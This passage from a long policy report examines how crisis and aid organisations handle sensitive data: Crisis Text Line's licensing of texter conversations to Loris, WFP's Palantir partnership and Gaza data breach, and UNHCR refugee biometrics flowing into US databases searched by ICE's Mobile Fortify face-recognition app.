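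A consent form could drive away someone in danger, but Crisis Text Line could have asked for consent afterwards. It already sends an optional survey when a conversation ends, and could have added a question about commercial use with "no" as the default. Few people might have agreed, and those who did would not have been typical. Such a sample would be a serious problem for a study of suicide but tolerable for a sales product.

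Pisani and colleagues note that the main US health privacy law generally does not apply to independent technology companies, and Reierson found that no US law requires a nonprofit or company to get consent for research on data it holds. University researchers did have to go through an institutional review board, an independent committee that checks studies on people and can waive consent when the data has no identifiers. Reierson adds that the rules for research on children are stricter and that minors also text the helpline. No institutional review board is known to have reviewed the Loris licence.

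### Why conversations are hard to anonymise

Pisani and colleagues describe how Crisis Text Line prepared transcripts for universities. It removed names, addresses, emails and social media handles, and obscured riskier details such as the name of a college. Each research team could access only the data its project needed, for up to a year, on a remote computer that blocked copying and exporting. According to boyd, Loris's agreement paralleled the one for researchers.

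Software can find email addresses because they have a fixed form, but identifying details in a life story are harder to find. Suppose a texter writes that her brother drowned the week before graduation and that her father coaches wrestling at her school. The message contains no name, number or address, yet many people in her town would know who she is. Removing these details would also make the transcript useless for many purposes, because its value for research lies in people's accounts of their troubles.

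A few such details can single someone out. If three unrelated facts are each true of one person in 1,000, the chance that anyone else among 845,545 texters fits all three is less than one in 1,000. A parent, a classmate or a violent partner might know those facts even if a stranger doesn't. Scrubbing software also misses some names. If one conversation in ten contained a name and the software caught 99% of them, 1,700 of the 1.7 million conversations would still contain a name.

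Research on re-identification supports this caution. Pisani and colleagues cite Philippe Golle, who estimated in 2006 that sex, postcode and date of birth could single out about 63% of Americans. They also cite Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov, who in 2008 identified Netflix subscribers in a supposedly anonymous set of film ratings by comparing the ratings with public reviews.

Language models have since made this sort of detective work much cheaper. In 2023 Robin Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave several models comments by real Reddit users and asked them to infer details such as the writer's location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and models could still infer such details after standard anonymising software had processed the comments. Correctly guessing a person's city doesn't identify her, but it makes her easier to identify.

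boyd says she knew that someone might identify people in the scrubbed data, which is why the contracts forbade researchers to try. A contract can deter a university that values its reputation. It does nothing about a thief. There is no evidence that Loris or anyone else identified a texter, so this remains a risk and not a known harm.

Crisis Text Line also overstated how far outsiders had checked its methods. After Politico's report, it quoted a 2018 letter in which EPIC had called it "a model steward of personal data". EPIC replied that the letter was based on a conversation about sharing data with academics, with no technical review, and that Crisis Text Line had not mentioned Loris. It added that no amount of scrubbing would make the commercial use acceptable. De-identification protects people from being recognised, but many of those who objected in 2022 objected to the use itself.

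### The ethics committee and the shared chief executive

The data ethics committee had 15 members from 13 institutions. Crisis Text Line received more than 100 applications from researchers and accepted 20 after reviews by its staff and the committee. The rules excluded any project that targeted a for-profit venture or planned to make money from its results, so Loris would not have qualified.

The committee never got to apply it. In *Authors' Reply* (2025), Pisani, Gallo and colleagues write that nobody on the committee knew about Loris. The journal's *Correction* (2024) to their paper on ethical data sharing qualifies this slightly. Bob Filbin, Crisis Text Line's chief data scientist and the committee's chair, knew about the licence by the time he and his co-authors submitted the paper, as did Shairi Turner, the chief medical officer. The outside members could assess only what staff showed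 them, so the organisation could avoid their scrutiny of a plan by not telling them about it.

For at least a year and a half, Lublin led both Crisis Text Line and Loris. This removed another check, because Crisis Text Line needed someone to press for tight limits on the data while Loris needed someone to press for as much of it as possible. Reierson describes this as the two organisations making deals with themselves.

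boyd's account shows that the board did more than sign what Lublin brought it. Members argued over the proposals and rejected any that would have given Loris full access to the systems. But the board was hardly neutral either, because the nonprofit would own much of the company and some members hoped to fund the helpline from dividends or a sale of shares.

Crisis Text Line also had the right to a seat on Loris's board, which could have let it monitor how the company used the data. Lublin left Loris in 2019, and Crisis Text Line's board removed her from the nonprofit in 2020, as The Hedgehog Review (2022) recounts. When Loris asked her to give up the seat, Crisis Text Line chose not to appoint anyone else.

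### The DELETE option

Texters could have their data erased by sending a codeword. Trujillo (2025), in *Response From Crisis Text Line*, says the word is DELETE and the request covers conversation records and contact details. boyd says the terms of service explained this option and volunteers learned to tell texters about it if they asked. Texters who neither read the terms nor asked would not have found out about it.

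It is unclear whether a deletion reached the scrubbed copies that Loris used. Erasing one texter's conversation from such a copy requires knowing which one is hers. If Crisis Text Line kept a key that connected phone numbers with scrubbed transcripts, it could have passed the request on, but a thief could have used the same key to link transcripts to phone numbers. If it kept no key, the scrubbed copy was safer, but she could not get her conversation removed from it. In either case, deleting the conversation would not have undone any training already done on it.

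### The case for the licence

Dena Trujillo, who became chief executive of Crisis Text Line after these events, defends the organisation in her response. She says that the relationship with Loris was public from the start, and that Crisis Text Line never made money from personally identifiable information and did not gain financially from sharing data. Loris was meant to spread calming techniques to other stressful conversations and, it was hoped, bring in income for the free service. She says the service has now handled nearly 10 million conversations, and that about two-thirds of texters who answer its survey report having no access to professional mental health care. According to Trujillo, Loris had no access to the data after early 2020.

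boyd fills in the alternatives the board faced. Grants were hard to sustain. Billing insurers would have done nothing for the many texters without insurance, and what the insurers really wanted was the data. Other groups offered to buy it outright, and the board refused them all. Big technology companies were sending their users in crisis to the helpline and often paying little or nothing towards the cost. She supported Loris for a less financial reason: if more people learned to talk as the volunteers did, fewer might need a crisis line. She struggled with the decision, and writes that she would not vote the same way now.

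This is a reasonable argument, and the organisation did need money. A free helpline cannot protect its users' privacy if it runs out of funds. The organisation also ended the arrangement within three days of Politico's report, faster than most institutions respond.

Several of these points are weaker than they seem. The launch post disclosed the relationship, but a suicidal person is unlikely to read it. The post also shows that Crisis Text Line hoped for financial gain, even though it reported none. boyd's rule of "No selling of data, period" is hard to reconcile with licensing data to a company that had promised a share of its revenue. In Popular Science's *One of the biggest suicide prevention hotlines amends its data-sharing practices*, Stanford privacy researcher Jennifer King drew a line between using the data to help other people and commercialising it.

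Ethical concerns probably did not end Loris's access to the data in early 2020. boyd writes that the board froze the agreement sometime in the roughly 18 months after staff raised wide-ranging concerns in June 2020, and that as chair she deliberately put other problems ahead of the Loris contract. Crisis Text Line has not explained why Loris stopped using the data several months before staff raised those concerns. The frozen agreement remained in place until Politico wrote about it.

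### Reierson and the journal

Reierson thinks the 2019 paper should be judged in light of Loris's licence, which was already a year old. The paper offered other organisations a guide to sharing sensitive data ethically, and reported that Crisis Text Line had considered a separate company for sharing data but decided against one. This would mislead readers, though it is not false, because it refers to a company that would manage access for researchers. Reierson also notes that a research paper based on the transcripts, co-written by Filbin, suggested "customer service" as a possible extension of its findings. Academic access can therefore contribute to commercial products even when the rules exclude companies.

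He also argues that the volunteers never consented. Trujillo replies that they accepted policies disclosing that Crisis Text Line might share anonymised data with researchers. A disclosure about researchers does not address his complaint about Loris.

Eysenbach agrees that a link to terms of service is not necessarily informed consent, and suggests that the "cardinal mistake" may have been to promise no commercial sharing and then change that policy. But he defends the paper's guidelines, because they covered only non-commercial research and required a review board's approval. The journal updated the authors' declared interests in December 2024 and found no grounds for retraction. It also reported that none of the authors had benefited financially from Loris.

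That seems right about the guidelines, which were careful. But Eysenbach is too generous when he says that later events tainted the paper. The licence came a year before publication, and two of the authors knew about it, though the publicity came later.

### What happened to the data, the models and Loris

On 31 January 2022 Brendan Carr, a commissioner at the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), wrote to Crisis Text Line and Loris demanding that they end the arrangement. Crisis Text Line announced its end the same day. Carr also asked the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to investigate. He made this request as a single commissioner, though Reierson attributes it to the FCC as a whole. No FTC case against either organisation is publicly known. The FTC's main consumer protection powers generally do not extend to genuine charities, though they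 would have covered Loris.

The FCC has continued to give the issue some attention. In 2025 it consulted on how to route texts to 988, the separate national suicide line, and EPIC (2025) thanked it for considering the risk that someone might make money from the data of people seeking help.

Crisis Text Line's account of the deletion has become firmer over time. In January 2022 it said it had made a "request" that Loris delete the data. In 2025 Trujillo wrote that it had "required the return or deletion" of everything Loris had accessed. Neither statement covers models or whether anyone checked that the data was gone. No regulator issued a model deletion order, which would have forced Loris to also destroy whatever it had built from the transcripts, and the public record doesn't show that Crisis Text Line asked it to do so.

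The break did not visibly harm Loris. The company had raised $7.1 million by April 2021, and the company directory Startupim lists another $12 million in April 2022, less than three months after Politico's report. These sums are consistent with the $19 million total in CDP Institute's *Contentsquare Buys Conversation Analytics Vendor Loris AI*. Trujillo says that Crisis Text Line severed all ties in 2022, but does not explain what happened to its shares in Loris.

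In October 2025 the analytics company Contentsquare completed its purchase of Loris for an undisclosed price (Contentsquare, 2025). In its announcement, the company praised Loris's "proprietary AI models", which it said had handled more than half a billion interactions, but did not mention Crisis Text Line. If those models retain anything learned from the crisis conversations, Contentsquare now owns it, which texters had even less reason to expect than Loris's involvement.

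## 2017–2026: the World Food Programme, Palantir and the Gaza breach

Crisis Text Line's board members eventually explained much of what Loris was allowed to do with texters' conversations, but WFP has not published its contract with Palantir. Palantir is an American company that sells software for combining and analysing large amounts of data. Its customers include the US military, intelligence agencies and immigration enforcement. WFP's main defence is that Palantir's software handles records about food, while records about people stay in a separate system called SCOPE.

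### SCOPE and its auditors

WFP built SCOPE to register the people it helps and track what they receive. According to a WFP leaflet for its country offices, the system can hold names, ages, gender, household size and location, photographs, fingerprints and iris scans. WFP's *Introduction* to the user manual describes a cloud-based platform that follows aid from registration to reporting. Some people also get a card to spend in local shops, and most cardholders prove who they are with a fingerprint.

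The system grew quickly. Privacy International's *One of the UN's largest aid programmes just signed a deal* reports 30 million people in 2019. WFP's *Internal Audit of SCOPE* (2021) counted almost 63.8 million identities by November 2020, in 68 of the 85 countries where WFP worked. WFP was actively managing only 20.2 million of them, and the other 43.6 million presumably include people who no longer needed aid, had died or were registered twice. WFP may have had good reasons to keep some of these records, but the auditors found that country offices did not always enforce its rules on managing data throughout its life cycle.

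The auditors also found that SCOPE had better privacy protections and access controls than other platforms, and they mostly criticized how people used it. Most country offices they contacted had no operational plan for managing people's data. Most privacy impact assessments came after SCOPE was running, too late to influence whether an office collected fingerprints. In October 2020, 41% of registrations came from outdated versions of the mobile app, which earlier audit work had linked to fraud and the mass manipulation of records.

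A 2017 audit had already called for "major improvement". Dissent's *IRIN* (2018), a blog post on press coverage of that audit, described WFP's handling of sensitive data as sloppy enough to put vulnerable people at risk. WFP replied that it was "working to get ahead of the curve" and would spend more on its systems. The 2021 auditors noted that late privacy assessments confirmed earlier audit findings.

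Much of the data never goes through SCOPE. In 2021 WFP had contracts with 977 charities and other non-governmental organisations, which together reached 105 million people. When WFP (2023) audited how these partners handle data, it found records in local databases, in spreadsheets and on paper. Many of the 16 partners it sampled had no privacy policy, and the auditors found weaknesses in how partners obtained and documented consent, decided how long to keep data, and responded to breaches. The sample was too small to show how common each problem was among the 977. Still, a person who agreed to give a fingerprint for food may have no record of what she agreed to, and WFP may not know who has copies of her data.

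### What Palantir's software does for WFP

Palantir and WFP began with a pilot in 2017 and announced a five-year partnership in February 2019. Privacy International's *Palantir and the UN’s World Food Programme are partnering* gives a reported figure of $45 million, which seems to be the value of what Palantir provided rather than what it charged WFP. Global Digital Justice Forum's *Drop Palantir* (2026), an open letter from civil society groups, describes the agreement as "pro bono" and counts only $2.5 million in related contracts that WFP gave Palantir between 2017 and 2024. IrisGuard similarly entered Jordan by offering a low price and free installation.

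The software, Foundry, integrates and analyses large amounts of data, according to Forrester's *The Total Economic Impact of Palantir Foundry*, a study on Palantir's website. A platform like Foundry could link separate WFP systems that track delays to wheat shipments, warehouse stock and the rations each district needs, so a planner could see which district will run out first and which warehouse could supply it. WFP built its own platform, the Digital Operations and Transformation System (DOTS), on Foundry. WFP says DOTS helped staff find information and anticipate problems when the pandemic closed transport routes.

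The 2017 pilot supported Optimus, a WFP tool that compares foods by nutritional value, source, delivery time and cost. Planners can use it to look for a cheaper but equally nourishing food basket, perhaps by swapping one food for a similar one or buying it elsewhere. In its 2019 announcement, WFP said that such changes had cut the cost of a food basket in Iraq by more than 10%, and that Optimus had saved over $30 million in total. WFP thought the savings could reach $100 million a year. These are WFP's own figures, and they don't separate Palantir's contribution from that of Optimus, which WFP already had.

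Planning of this kind needs prices, stocks, travel times and headcounts, but not names, so WFP's assurance about personal data is plausible. However, the announcement also said the shared data would improve cash payments, and a payment system has to record who was paid.

According to the open letter, the data that goes into the systems WFP has built on Foundry covers what food is moving, its origin, route and any obstacles, who transports it, which partners distribute it and where, and who receives it. Privacy International's *World Food Programme expand Palantir partnership* describes the data on recipients as "in aggregate form", meaning totals for groups, not records of individuals.

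### Does personal data reach Palantir?

WFP has given much the same answer since 2019. That year it stressed that Palantir would not see data that could be linked to specific individuals, according to Privacy International's *World Food Programme signs Palantir to provide data analytics*. More recently, Jean-Martin Bauer, who directs WFP's food security and nutrition analysis, told a session of the UN Committee on World Food Security that "there is no beneficiary data" in the Palantir software WFP uses. WFP repeated this to all its staff, according to the open letter.

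Bauer probably meant that the software holds no records of individuals. A claim that it holds nothing at all about the people WFP feeds would be hard to reconcile with the totals. Even the narrower claim is open to doubt for two reasons, though neither disproves it.

An audit of outside companies' access to WFP's data (WFP, 2020) examined four partnerships and contracts in the autumn of 2019, about half a year after the Palantir announcement. The auditors found that WFP was trying to anonymise and encrypt data before outsiders received it. But weaknesses in the platforms they reviewed allowed staff to upload data, including personal data, "without robust preventive or detective controls", and nobody was actively reviewing the logs of what outside users did. Even if WFP told staff not to upload a list of names, it might not have noticed if someone did.

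The audit does not name the four partners, so Palantir may not have been among them. The auditors did not examine access to people's data through SCOPE, which an earlier audit had covered. WFP agreed to fix the problems, most of them by early 2021. The audit shows that a promise about personal data could have failed at WFP in 2019, but it does not show that this one did.

The other reason comes from Tech for Bad, a campaign against aid agencies' dependence on big technology companies. According to the open letter, the campaign's researchers found in June 2026 that WFP's own reporting listed DOTS among the main applications in the SCOPE "ecosystem", where it was used for "data reconciliation". Reconciliation means checking that two sets of records agree. Whether it involves personal data depends on how detailed the records are.

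Suppose WFP planned rations for 5,000 households at one site and 4,870 collected them. Software can compare the two totals without personal data, but it needs a row for each household, probably with a case number, to identify the 130 that missed their rations. That row would be personal data even without a name, because WFP could look up the number. It would also break the 2019 promise, which covered anything that could be linked to an individual.

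For now, the only evidence for WFP's assurance is its own word. WFP could largely settle the question by publishing a list of the fields that pass from SCOPE to DOTS, which would not expose anyone.

### How totals can expose a group

Aggregate data can be dangerous even if WFP's assurance is accurate. The table shows how many households collected food on three dates at three distribution points in an invented district. It contains no personal data.

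| Distribution point | 1 May | 15 May | 29 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Road | 1,200 | 1,195 | 1,210 |
| River Village | 640 | 310 | 0 |
| School | 500 | 835 | 1,140 |
| District total | 2,340 | 2,340 | 2,350 |

River Village emptied in a month. About 330 households left before the middle of May and 310 after, and the School gained almost the same numbers. If everyone in the area knows that River Village belongs to one religious minority, an armed group that reads this table knows where that minority went, roughly how many they are, and when they travelled.

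Deleting the headcounts would not help much if the delivery records stayed in the system, because anyone who knows the ration can work out how many people a delivery was meant to feed. Suppose each person gets 9 kilograms of flour per distribution and an average household has five members. A delivery of 28.8 tonnes to River Village then feeds 3,200 people, or 640 households. A delivery of 13.95 tonnes two weeks later feeds 310 households.

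Totals can sometimes reveal a single family as well. If a site serves 1,060 people in 212 households on Monday and 1,069 people in 213 households on Tuesday, and nothing else has changed, a family of nine has arrived. This could help someone who is looking for a couple with seven children to find them.

One standard defence is to add a random number of around 10 to each total, which would blur the family of nine but hardly affect the picture of 330 households leaving River Village. Another is to publish only the district total, which would hide the move completely because that total barely changes. But a planner who sees only the district total cannot tell which site needs flour. WFP needs precise, recent figures for each site to do its job, and those figures expose people. Aggregation therefore can't provide all the protection, and much depends on who can read the data and what the contract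 lets them do with it.

Critics raised a version of this problem at the start. Responsible Data's *Open Letter to WFP re* (2019) warned of a "mosaic effect", in which separately harmless datasets identify people when combined. WFP uses Foundry to combine datasets, so the function it benefits from also creates this risk. The 2026 open letter adds that data on routes, obstacles and food supplies could help someone control civilians' access to food, but says there is no proof this has happened.

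### The leaked audit and the new contract

In June 2026 Tech for Bad published its report on how far the partnership had spread. Its petition two months later, *Tell the UN World Food Programme* (2026), quotes the report's finding that WFP was "growing, scaling and 'investing heavily'" in the Foundry platform. Privacy International, summarising the report, says that Foundry is reportedly "the cornerstone of the WFP data ecosystem" and that data from WFP's partner organisations might be fed into it without their informed consent. According to the open letter, WFP now uses DOTS in most of its logistics and supply chain work worldwide.

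On 7 August, Jessica Le Masurier of France24 and PassBlue, a news site that covers the UN, disclosed a leaked August 2025 internal audit of the partnership. The auditors had rated the partnership's failures in privacy and risk management "high priority", their most serious rating. According to the open letter, they found that key privacy concerns about DOTS, from inside and outside WFP, "have not been adequately addressed". They also found no "clearly defined exit strategy".

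Kimery (2026) reported in *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* that the audit also raised concerns about "identity governance". In software, this usually means controlling which accounts can see which data, so it isn't evidence that records of aid recipients had reached Palantir. It is relevant to who can read a table like the one above.

The 2020 auditors warned WFP that technology donated by partners could lead to commercial agreements later. They wrote that WFP had not estimated what these agreements would cost or compared the donors fairly with other suppliers. They gave the example of data visualisation software that a vendor had provided for free, which staff adopted widely and WFP then had to pay for. To leave a platform like Foundry, WFP would have to copy out its data and rebuild both the rules that clean and connect its datasets and the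 tools its planners use every day, without interrupting food deliveries.

WFP almost certainly renewed the contract, though accounts of the date differ. In its petition of 11 August, Tech for Bad, citing Le Masurier, said WFP was finalising a new five-year contract and would sign it that month. According to the September open letter, WFP renewed for five years "this July". In October, the Association for Progressive Communications' *Drop Palantir* (2026) used the phrase "reportedly renewed". WFP has not published the terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether the new contract fixes the exit problem that the auditors identified, or what it allows Palantir to do with the data.

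WFP has a case for staying with Palantir. If its savings figures are roughly right, the software frees money for food, and replacing it during several famines would be risky. Building its own platform would not guarantee better management either. WFP's headquarters spent an estimated $47.3 million on SCOPE between 2013 and 2020, slightly more than the reported value of the Palantir deal, but the 2021 auditors found that the project had lacked a consistent owner or strategy. These are reasons to leave slowly and carefully, but they don't explain why WFP had no exit plan after eight years or why it can't publish the contract.

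The letter's signatories want WFP to withdraw from the contract, set a timetable for leaving and commission an independent public review. Much of their objection would remain even if Palantir never misused any data, because WFP needs people on every side of a war to believe it is neutral. Palantir works for the US military and entered a strategic partnership with Israel's defence ministry in January 2024. A driver who suspects, rightly or wrongly, that one of the armies can see his route may refuse to drive.

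According to the Association for Progressive Communications, WFP is preparing to lead supply chain reforms across the whole UN, which could bring other agencies' data into the same platform. In *Undoing Platform Humanitarianism*, Martin and Tsui take the partnership's survival as a sign that public objections cannot stop such deals. That may be too pessimistic, since Crisis Text Line dropped Loris within three days of a news story. But Crisis Text Line depended on donations and texters' trust, and it didn't run its helpline on Loris's software.

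### Has Palantir learned from the data?

The World Food Programme confirms that its data is in Palantir's software. One reported clause makes it uncertain whether Palantir only hosts the data.

The open letter says a 2020 "legal audit" reportedly flagged contract language that allowed Palantir to "utilise data for performance improvement". The phrase does not appear in the findings of WFP's published 2020 audit of outside access, so the letter presumably refers to another document. The evidence is a second-hand report of a few words from a contract that has since been replaced or extended.

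On the narrowest reading, those words could let Palantir study slow searches and errors to make WFP's own system run faster, which would be ordinary maintenance. They might also let it study how WFP's staff use Foundry and build what it learns into the version that other customers buy. On the broadest reading, Palantir could train models on the content of the data, such as how long convoys take to cross a front line or how demand for food changes after an attack. Few companies have data like that, and it would interest armies as well as aid agencies.

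Only the last of these would be training, and there is no public evidence that Palantir has done it. But WFP's assurance about personal data does not rule it out, because a model that predicts convoy delays can be trained without anyone's name. Responsible Data made this point in a 2019 letter, suggesting that the risks came from "the models that are extracted from WFP's data" and not from data sharing. WFP has responded about privacy, but its critics were also asking who benefits from what can be learned from the data.

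In the 2019 announcement, Palantir's chief executive, Alexander Karp, said the company believed in WFP's mission and was helping it deliver more food without increasing costs. He did not say whether Palantir could use the data to improve its products.

There is a weak case for classifying the partnership as evaluation. WFP measured how much Optimus saved in real operations and published the result in a joint announcement with Palantir, which is good advertising for both. But the savings measured were in the cost of food baskets, and no known test used individuals' records. There is also no sign that Palantir has used WFP's data as a search gallery. WFP itself searches SCOPE's biometrics for duplicates, and has since started using AI tools for this as well. Palantir could do the same only if the biometrics left SCOPE, and nothing public suggests that they have.

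### The Gaza breach

On 14 May 2026 someone broke into the Self-Registration Application, an online system that people in Gaza use to sign up for WFP's food and cash. WFP used it only in Palestine. On 31 May WFP told aid recipients in a Telegram message that "unauthorized parties" had accessed their data. Antoniuk's *UN food agency investigates breach exposing data of Gaza aid recipients* reports that the exposed data included names, identification numbers, phone numbers and locations, down to the neighbourhood.

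The New Humanitarian's *Data of 600,000 Gaza households exposed in WFP cyber-attack* (2026) made the scale of the breach public on 2 June. Gaza has roughly 2.1 million people, so 600,000 households would average only 3.5 members each, which is small for Gaza. The file may contain duplicates, or families separated by the war may have registered as more than one household. Either way, it probably covers most of the population.

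WFP said it had acted immediately to shut down the platform, contain the intrusion and strengthen security. But 17 days passed between the intrusion and the message. It is not publicly known when WFP first noticed the break-in, so it is unclear how long it knew before the message went out. The GDPR gives an ordinary organisation 72 hours after discovering a serious breach to tell its regulator, but WFP, like UNHCR, is immune from such laws. *Surveilled, targeted, and now hacked* (Fatafta, Coppi and Khan, 2026) contains a joint statement in which civil society groups condemned the attack and called on WFP to protect the people affected.

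The breach came between two waves of criticism of Palantir, and the stories are easy to merge. The three systems involved are different, however.

| System | What it holds | Connection to Palantir | Affected by the breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCOPE | Personal data and biometrics of aid recipients in many countries | WFP's reporting lists DOTS in SCOPE's "ecosystem" | No, according to WFP |
| DOTS | Supply chain data and totals of recipients | WFP built it on Foundry | No, according to WFP |
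| Self-Registration Application | Names, identification numbers, phone numbers and locations in Gaza | None shown, and WFP denies one | Yes |

WFP's denial of a link to Palantir is credible, because a registration form and a logistics platform do different jobs and nobody has produced evidence that they share data. Tech for Bad points out that WFP has declined to give detailed technical information, so the denial is impossible to check. But WFP's refusal to give those details is not evidence of a link.

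There is no evidence that the stolen records have reached an AI system. A list of names and phone numbers is of little use for training one, and the fields that WFP disclosed include no faces or fingerprints. The danger is that someone could use the records to look people up. In Gaza, an attacker could use a name, an identification number and a neighbourhood to help find a particular person, and a fraudster could use a phone number to pose as WFP and promise food. The records could also supply the names missing from the table of distribution points, since they show who registered in which neighbourhood. Because of this mosaic effect, WFP cannot judge how safe its totals are without considering what else has leaked.

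WFP had planned to introduce SCOPE fully in Palestine during 2026, according to the New Humanitarian story republished by The African Mirror. This might make people's data safer, because the 2021 auditors rated SCOPE's protections above those of other platforms. But a future breach could then expose fingerprints or iris scans, which people cannot change.

When WFP announced the breach, the attacker's identity and method of entry were not public, and it was unclear whether anyone had leaked the data further. WFP suspended registration while it investigated. According to Tech for Bad, WFP had reopened the portal by 11 August, before the independent investigation had finished. People in Gaza who needed to register for food had to give their details to the same system again.

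## 2019–2026: refugee biometrics in United States databases and a street face-search app

WFP says it keeps its biometrics in its own system, but UNHCR shares some refugees' biometrics with the US government, which can search them. In January 2019, UNHCR agreed to send fingerprints, iris scans and photographs of every refugee it refers for resettlement in the United States to US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), the part of DHS that decides refugee applications. Since May 2025, US immigration officers have had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, which photographs people in the street and searches DHS's databases for them. Most of the links between the refugee camp and the app are publicly documented, but some are only inferred.

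### The 2019 arrangement

A refugee may spend years in a camp between registering with UNHCR and meeting an American official, and someone else might buy or steal her resettlement place in the meantime. In Nextgov's *DHS is Collecting Biometrics on Thousands of Refugees*, USCIS says it wants biometrics because they ensure an "unbroken continuity of identity over time and between different locations". If the fingerprints from the camp match those from the interview and the airport, the same person appeared each time, which the names and birthdays that UNHCR already sent could not prove. The State Department had been making a similar case since 2004, according to Loiselle.

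One-to-one matching is enough for this purpose, because the officer only needs to check that the woman at the interview is the woman who registered. But UNHCR sends the data directly into IDENT, DHS's main biometric database, where software can also run one-to-many searches. By 2019 IDENT covered more than 250 million people. DHS's *Automated Biometric Identification System (IDENT)* (2012), an assessment of the system's privacy risks, lists national security, law enforcement, immigration, intelligence and background checks among IDENT's uses. A record that UNHCR supplied to confirm one refugee's identity can therefore become part of a gallery searched for many other purposes.

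DHS plans to replace IDENT with a newer system, HART, and to store the refugees' biometrics there too. GAO (2026), the spending watchdog of the US Congress, reports that DHS decided in October 2025 to dissolve the office that supervised its major purchases, but had restored at least part of it by May 2026.

USCIS does not ask refugees for consent before it receives their biometrics. It relies on UNHCR to tell them that their data may be shared. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch told Nextgov that language barriers and the "enormous power disparities" between agencies and refugees make informed consent difficult. The Rohingya registration suggests that his concern was justified. Refugees who hope to leave a camp permanently are also unlikely to object to a step in that process.

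### People who never arrive

In 2018, the year before the arrangement began, USCIS reviewed nearly 85,000 cases and approved fewer than a quarter of them. It rejected 33,485 and closed 30,438 for unspecified reasons. DHS stated in its privacy assessment of the arrangement that when people drop out, it "may in those cases continue to hold biometrics on individuals it may not encounter". If later years resembled 2018, most of the cases behind UNHCR's transfers would belong to people the United States did not admit.

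However, DHS already had biometrics on many of these people. According to DHS's *Refugee Case Processing and Security Vetting* (2017), USCIS officers overseas photograph and fingerprint every applicant aged 13½ to 79, at or before the interview. They add the fingerprints to IDENT and check them against the FBI's database and the military's ABIS, whose portable devices the Taliban captured in Afghanistan. Someone whom USCIS interviewed and rejected in 2018 was therefore probably already in IDENT, independently of UNHCR.

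UNHCR's data adds most where USCIS has none, as with people who drop out before USCIS takes their fingerprints. USCIS probably also lacks biometrics for young children, which UNHCR collects from the age of five. UNHCR's data also includes iris scans, which the 2017 assessment does not list among the biometrics USCIS takes.

Suppose UNHCR refers a 20-year-old Sudanese woman for resettlement in the United States in 2020, and she gives up waiting before her interview. Five years later she arrives by another route and an officer takes her fingerprints. If the search covers UNHCR's records, it could return the name and nationality she gave in the camp. This might support her asylum claim by showing that she fled years ago. The officer might also learn who she is when she would rather not say, or question a date of birth that an interviewer wrote down incorrectly.

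Even a correct match can do harm if an official misunderstands what it means. According to Loiselle, UNHCR handed refugee registration in Kenya to the government in 2016, and the agency's biometric data went into the national register. An estimated 40,000 people registered as refugees turned out to be Kenyan citizens. The state refused identity cards to several who had been registered as children, because it took their fingerprints in the refugee database as proof that they were foreigners.

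### Who has access, and for how long

DHS shares its biometric database with national security and counterterrorism agencies, including the Justice, Defense and State departments. Under the privacy assessment for the UNHCR arrangement, these agencies could see a refugee's data if they showed a "mission-related need" and DHS had found "derogatory information" about the person. According to Nextgov, officials did not specify what would meet either condition. "Derogatory information" could presumably mean a link to an armed group, but might also include an inconsistent interview answer.

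In an assessment that covers data sharing with Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, DHS also states more generally that it may share USCIS biometrics held in IDENT with other parts of DHS and with federal, state, local and foreign agencies. USCIS must approve, and DHS must decide that the recipient needs the data for national security, law enforcement or a similar task. The approval requirement is a much stronger safeguard if USCIS considers each request individually than if it can approve a whole category of searches once.

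The retention rule is loose. The phrase "may continue to hold" sets no date, and neither Nextgov nor Loiselle gives a number of years for UNHCR's biometrics. DHS's general notice for IDENT in 2007 set an outer limit of 75 years. The written case files have separate rules, which DHS set out in 2017:

- The State Department deletes its refugee case records when they are 15 years old.
- USCIS keeps records in one of its case systems for 25 years after the last action.
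- USCIS opens a permanent file on everyone its officers interview overseas, and DHS transfers it to the National Archives 100 years after the person's birth.

UNHCR could have tried to limit its own handling of the data, but it also treats case files as permanent. Haberkorn describes UNHCR's guidance on retention limits in resettlement as "forthcoming".

### How Mobile Fortify works

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the United States, began using Mobile Fortify on 20 May 2025. The public learned of it five weeks later, when the news site 404 Media reported on leaked emails. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), ICE's sister agency, runs the matching systems. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises an internal privacy analysis that 404 Media obtained. A search works like this:

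1. An officer points a phone at someone's face. The app sends the photograph to CBP's Traveler Verification Service, which also checks travellers at ports of entry.
2. Software from the Japanese company NEC turns the face into a template and compares it with stored ones.
3. If there is no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips, and the system searches IDENT for those fingerprints.
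4. The app displays possible matches with names, dates of birth and other details. According to Just Futures Law (2026), a legal group that opposes the app, these can include a deportation order.
5. DHS keeps the photograph and fingerprints for 15 years, whether or not they matched anyone.

According to the analysis, ICE "does not provide the opportunity for individuals to decline or consent", and officers may scan people regardless of citizenship. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union quotes a passage under which CBP keeps photographs of citizens as part of its Automated Targeting System, even when they produce no match. A search therefore adds to DHS's records, and someone DHS had never photographed will have a picture on file after one street scan.

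In *Mobile Fortify*, an entry in DHS's public inventory of AI systems, ICE justifies the app by stating that officers in the field often have limited information and have to check several separate databases. The app gives them one place to look. The entry also lists protecting victims among the benefits, and an officer who finds an injured person without papers would benefit from knowing who that person is.

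A face search may match a person to a stranger, so it cannot prove identity as DHS's term "verification" suggests. According to a 404 Media headline cited by EPIC (2025), the app searches a collection of 200 million images. If the software made one false match per billion comparisons, someone not in the collection would still have about an 18% chance of matching somebody else. CBP's actual error rate is not public. NEC's software may adjust its scores for large databases, but any system would be less reliable with a photograph of someone turning away in bad light.

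By February 2026, officers had used the app about 100,000 times, according to WIRED reporting summarised by the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. In June, *ICE's Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* (Cox, 2026) reported that ICE planned to give a face recognition app for checking immigration status to potentially more than a thousand state and local police forces that have agreed to help enforce immigration law.

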